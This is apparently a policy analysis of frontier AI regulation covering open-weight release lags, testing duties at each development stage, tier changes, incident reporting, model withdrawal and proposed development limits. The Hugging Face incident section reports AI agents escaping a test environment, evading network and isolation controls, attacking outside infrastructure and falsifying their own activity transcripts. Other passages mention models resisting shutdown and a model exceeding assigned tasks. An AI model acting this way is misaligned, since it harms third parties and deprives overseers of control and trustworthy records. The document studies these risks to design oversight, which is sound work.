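| Defenders' head start | Share of flaws fixed | Each attack needs one flaw | Each attack needs three flaws |
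|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30% | Over 99% | 88% |
| 6 months | 60% | 92% | 28% |

In this example, a head start of 3 months helps little, even for well-built software. Doubling the head start would help a great deal if attackers need to combine flaws, as would doubling the rate of repair. Governments have more control over the rate of repair. They could pay maintainers of free software to fix flaws faster, which would help regardless of what open-weight developers do.

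These calculations treat the lag as fixed, but withholding a model may lengthen it. Some open-weight developers train their models on the outputs of stronger hosted ones, which they can't do without access. On the other hand, if a developer announces what a withheld model can do, every competitor learns that the capability is possible and roughly where to look for it, which could shorten the lag.

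Open-weight developers can also lengthen the lag themselves. If DeepSeek keeps its L3 models hosted rather than releasing their weights, and Alibaba and Tencent keep reducing their models' cyber skills, a model that is strong at cyberattacks may become downloadable much later than general benchmarks suggest. Official opinion in China is also moving toward caution. The Actualno article reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, warned in September 2026 that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down.

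Withholding a dangerous open-weight model works only if every developer able to build one does the same, because attackers need only one model. Suppose five companies can build an open-weight model of a certain strength, and each independently has an 80% chance of deciding not to publish it. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A promise by one company therefore delays release only a little unless the others make it too, and the same is true of a rule that covers developers in only one country.

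The published lags are also weak evidence about biology, because AISI measured cyber tasks and Epoch estimated general ability. A specialised biological model can be released openly as soon as it is finished, without a hosted model having reached the same capability first. Even where a lag exists, 4 to 7 months is too short to prepare a vaccine. Withholding a hosted model therefore achieves much less in biology if an open-weight equivalent follows within the year, and the decision whether to release the open-weight model matters more.

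## When the duties apply and how a model changes tier

Most of the duties described so far begin when a developer is about to release a model, and by then the model may have existed for months. Suppose a developer trains a model from January to April, has its engineers start using it in May, releases it to the public in August, and connects it to new tools in October. If the law requires one test before release, outsiders examine the model only in August.

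### Five points at which a duty can start

| The duty starts | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Weak security, and plans for a model that the developer is not ready to control | Delay to the whole project, on the strength of a forecast |
| During training | Dangerous ability that appears early, and accidents while the model practises with tools | Repeated tests of unfinished versions |
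| Before internal use | Escapes, theft, misuse by staff, and use of the model to build its successor | Slower research |
| Before release | Misuse by customers and strangers | A later launch |
| After a substantial change | Ability that updates and tools have added | More tests, and disputes over what counts as substantial |

A duty that applies before training can cover only the developer's plans, security and forecast of what the model will do, because there is no model to test yet. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He says Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends).

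During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model and can screen each one. A developer that screened a copy each time training compute doubled would run only four tests from 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A low score would be provisional, because later training may add the missing ability, but a high score would give the developer time to tighten security.

Full testing before internal use is harder to fit into a company's work. A developer that produces a new version every week would have four more waiting by the time officials finished a 30-day review of the first. A more sensible rule would require a quick screening test and secure working conditions for every version, and a full test only before many employees use a model or before it acts without supervision.

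American federal policy has focused on the later stages. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) observes that the federal measures of June 2026 regulated how people use AI and left its development to the companies. An earlier draft of President Trump's order reportedly gave officials 90 days with a model instead of 30, but still only before release. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Amos Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

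### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability when the models escaped the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, and some falsified the transcripts of their own activity.

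The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI says was "not intended for public release". GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, during the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 21 July. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

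A rule that applied only before release would not have covered the internal model, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it. European law has a similar gap, since the AI Act essentially covers models that a developer has put on the EU market. OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks that Sol's involvement probably triggered the duty to report, and that the internal model alone could not have triggered it. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

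The Act's definition of a serious incident adds to the uncertainty, because legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and its reference to property seems to mean physical objects. The duty to report a cyberattack therefore rests on the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, neither of which is binding.

California's SB 53 already covers internal use, but its definition of an incident is too narrow to include many cases like this one. A state executive order has asked officials to recommend a wider definition. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, or any escape from its controls, even if no one is hurt. It would also apply this duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, because SB 53 covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and no public data shows whether OpenAI's internal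 model exceeded that threshold.

#### How the federal bills treat tests and internal use

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
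- concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Each counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents' false transcripts look like concealment, but the agents produced them during a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" doesn't require a controlled environment.

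Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill, but they probably did not have such a case in mind when they wrote the exclusion. They could fix the exclusion by ending it as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. Without some exclusion, companies would have to report every alarming result that a good test is supposed to produce.

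The SAFE AI Act would cover the internal model more directly. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs says one reason for the bill is that companies' models "break out of test environments".

Even this rule might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because evaluators have to run a model to test it. The law also needs standards for the test itself. Evaluators could limit the number of agents, cut off the internet physically instead of relying on software, and keep activity records where the agents can't alter them. They could start with a few agents and add more only if the controls hold. These precautions should also apply to outside testers, whose computers may be less secure than the developer's.

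### What should trigger a new test

Further training is the most obvious trigger for a new test, but the law has to define how much training counts. If a test were required only when an update adds 5% to a model's training compute, a developer could make ten updates of 2% each and increase the total by 22% (1.02^10 = 1.219) without triggering one. Regulators should count all training since the last full test. They should also order a test after any training aimed at a dangerous field, however small, since fine-tuning can add a specific skill with little training. The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves the definition of a "substantial modification" to a rule that officials would have to write within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

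New tools, such as lasting memory or control of laboratory equipment, should also trigger a test, even though the weights stay the same. A higher limit on how long the model may work, or a change that lets many copies cooperate, should trigger one too.

A jump in a screening score is a useful trigger because it can reveal changes nobody expected, but it has to be larger than chance would explain. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks in one month and 48 of 100 new ones in the next, the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks each time, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the same 8-point rise would justify a full test.

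A real incident should trigger a test even if every test score looks reassuring. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to report near misses too, and a near miss is also a good reason to retest. The developer should also test its other models that share training methods or tools with the model involved, because they may have the same fault.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that evaluation must continue after deployment. But if every change required a long review, developers would put off useful repairs. A developer that finds a way around its filters should be able to fix the problem that day and test the updated model afterwards.

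### A model that moves up after release

In this invented example, a model enters the higher cyber tier when it completes a simulated attack on a company network in 25% of runs with safeguards off. Testers do 40 runs per test and allow 100 million tokens for each run.

| | Before release in March | After new tools in June |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Original | Unchanged |
| Tools | Command line | Command line, network scanner, lasting memory and several cooperating copies |
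| Successful runs | 4 of 40 (10%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| 95% bound nearest the threshold | At most about 21% | At least about 31% |
| Tier | Lower | Higher |

Both placements are justified whichever side bears the burden of proof. In March the developer can show that the true rate is below 25%, and in June the regulator can show that it is above 25%. A rule under which models were reassessed only after training would have missed the change, because the developer did no training.

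If the developer launches the tools on 1 June and finishes the test on 24 June, attackers can use a model in the wrong tier for more than three weeks. The developer should therefore test the tools before offering them. At AISI's price of about $85 a run, the 40 runs would cost about $3,400.

What happens next depends on who controls the tools. If they work only on the developer's servers, the public can keep the March version while vetted users get the new one. If anyone can build similar tools, the March version belongs in the higher tier too, and the first testers were wrong to test it with only a command line. If the developer had published the weights, it could warn people but could not withdraw the model.

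### How tiers age

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. As developers learn to train more efficiently, a dangerous model needs less compute and may fall below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in 2029. Cheaper chips also let more companies train ordinary models above 10^26 FLOP.

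A fixed capability threshold avoids the first problem but can eventually cover ordinary models. Suppose 5 new models cross it in the first year and the number doubles annually. In the fourth year, 40 new models would cross it, more than the 24 that the NSA's three teams could fully review in the earlier example. The ability may also be less dangerous by then if defenders have fixed the flaws it exploits.

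A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it permits more danger as the models on the market become more capable, as DeepSeek's levels do. That is safe only if defences improve as quickly. Regulators could use a relative measure to choose which models to screen, and fixed abilities to decide which duties apply.

#### Review, expiry and moving down

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
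|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review by officials | Regular updates without a new law | Models may change between reviews |
| Changes that need legislators' approval | Harder for one agency or company to influence | Deadlock keeps an old threshold in force |
| Expiry date | Officials have to justify keeping a rule | Deadlock removes the protection |
| Conditions for moving a model down | Duties end when the danger does | Developers will press for it whenever rivals catch up |

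Under the 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, Biometric Update reports. That process is probably too slow for AI. The July FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official change the thresholds by rule, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes only a power to raise them. With only that power, officials could exempt ordinary models but could not cover small, efficient ones that had become dangerous. The thresholds should be reviewed every year and after any serious incident, and each review should allow them to be raised or lowered.

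Expiry dates work better for orders against a particular model than for general thresholds. Under the same bill, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and officials could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. The government would therefore have to justify the restriction. If a whole tier expired the same way, a divided Congress could end the testing of dangerous models by failing to renew the tier.

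Moving a model down a tier should take more evidence than moving it up, because testers may miss a capability the model has. A regulator could require that two separate teams, using the best tools then available, find the model below the threshold. It could also lower a model's tier when defences have improved, for instance once most users have installed patches for the flaws the model can exploit. A competitor's hosted model should not count as a reason to lower the tier, because the competitor can still restrict who uses it.

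### Withdrawing a model or deciding not to release it

In the best-known withdrawal so far, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 under a US government order, three days after Fable 5's public release. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company attributed the suspension to US export control restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

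The underlying concern was probably the models' cyber ability, because officials also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But export controls are a poor substitute for a testing law. They are usually meant to keep technology from foreign buyers, and here they also cut off Anthropic's American customers. An order under a tiered scheme could specify the threshold the model had crossed and the test result that would allow it back on the market. The FRONTIER Act would require something similar, because each emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it.

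Withdrawing a model is more disruptive than delaying its release because people have come to depend on it. The Kill Switch Act allows for this by requiring officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps before a shutdown, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would count as refused if officials did not respond within five days. This process heavily favours speed over fairness, although the company could also go to court.

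The power to withdraw a model matters more when review before release is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a federal blueprint under which the evaluator could not block a model and the developer could release it once a deadline passed. Officials who discovered a danger after the deadline would need another way to act.

A developer can also decide not to release a model. Suppose a company cancels a launch because the model repeatedly went beyond the tasks staff gave it in internal tests. The problem is the model's behaviour, which a tier based only on cyber or biological ability might not catch.

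A developer that cancels a release for safety reasons should have to tell the regulator why it did so and what it will do with the model, because staff may still run it. The regulator could then warn other developers that may be about to meet the same problem, without naming the company.

### Limits on development itself

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers go further than tests at particular stages and agree on common limits for their models, which they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Business Standard reports that he fears AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace progress in monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

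The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the n tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

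Developers can easily measure perplexity throughout training, before they know what else a model can do. Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency that a compute threshold doesn't capture. But it depends on how a model divides text. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, and another splits it into 200 and has a perplexity of 4, both give the whole passage the same probability (16^100 = 4^200). A perplexity limit for all developers would therefore have to use the same secret text for everyone and measure prediction per character.

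A more serious objection is that how well a model predicts text doesn't always show how dangerous it is. Reinforcement learning or new tools can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A small biology model might predict English badly and still design a dangerous protein. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover these cases, which brings back the difficulties of testing for dangerous abilities.

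The agreement would also depend on every leading developer joining and letting outsiders check unreleased models. The companies furthest ahead would stop first, and their competitors would catch up until several companies had reached the limit, each with a reason to cross it. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, so American developers can't expect the government to enforce the agreement soon.

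Others have proposed slowing progress instead of setting a fixed stopping point. Amodei suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. If a generation takes 120 days and developers can do no useful work during a 90-day wait, they would go from about three generations a year to fewer than two. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit the growth of capabilities and also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the government ask a court to halt development if other measures failed.

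Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control. Both positions require someone to recognise dangerous progress before it is complete. Perplexity could help with this, even if it makes a poor limit. A developer whose model reached an agreed perplexity during training could be required to stop for a full dangerous-capability test, then continue if the result was acceptable.
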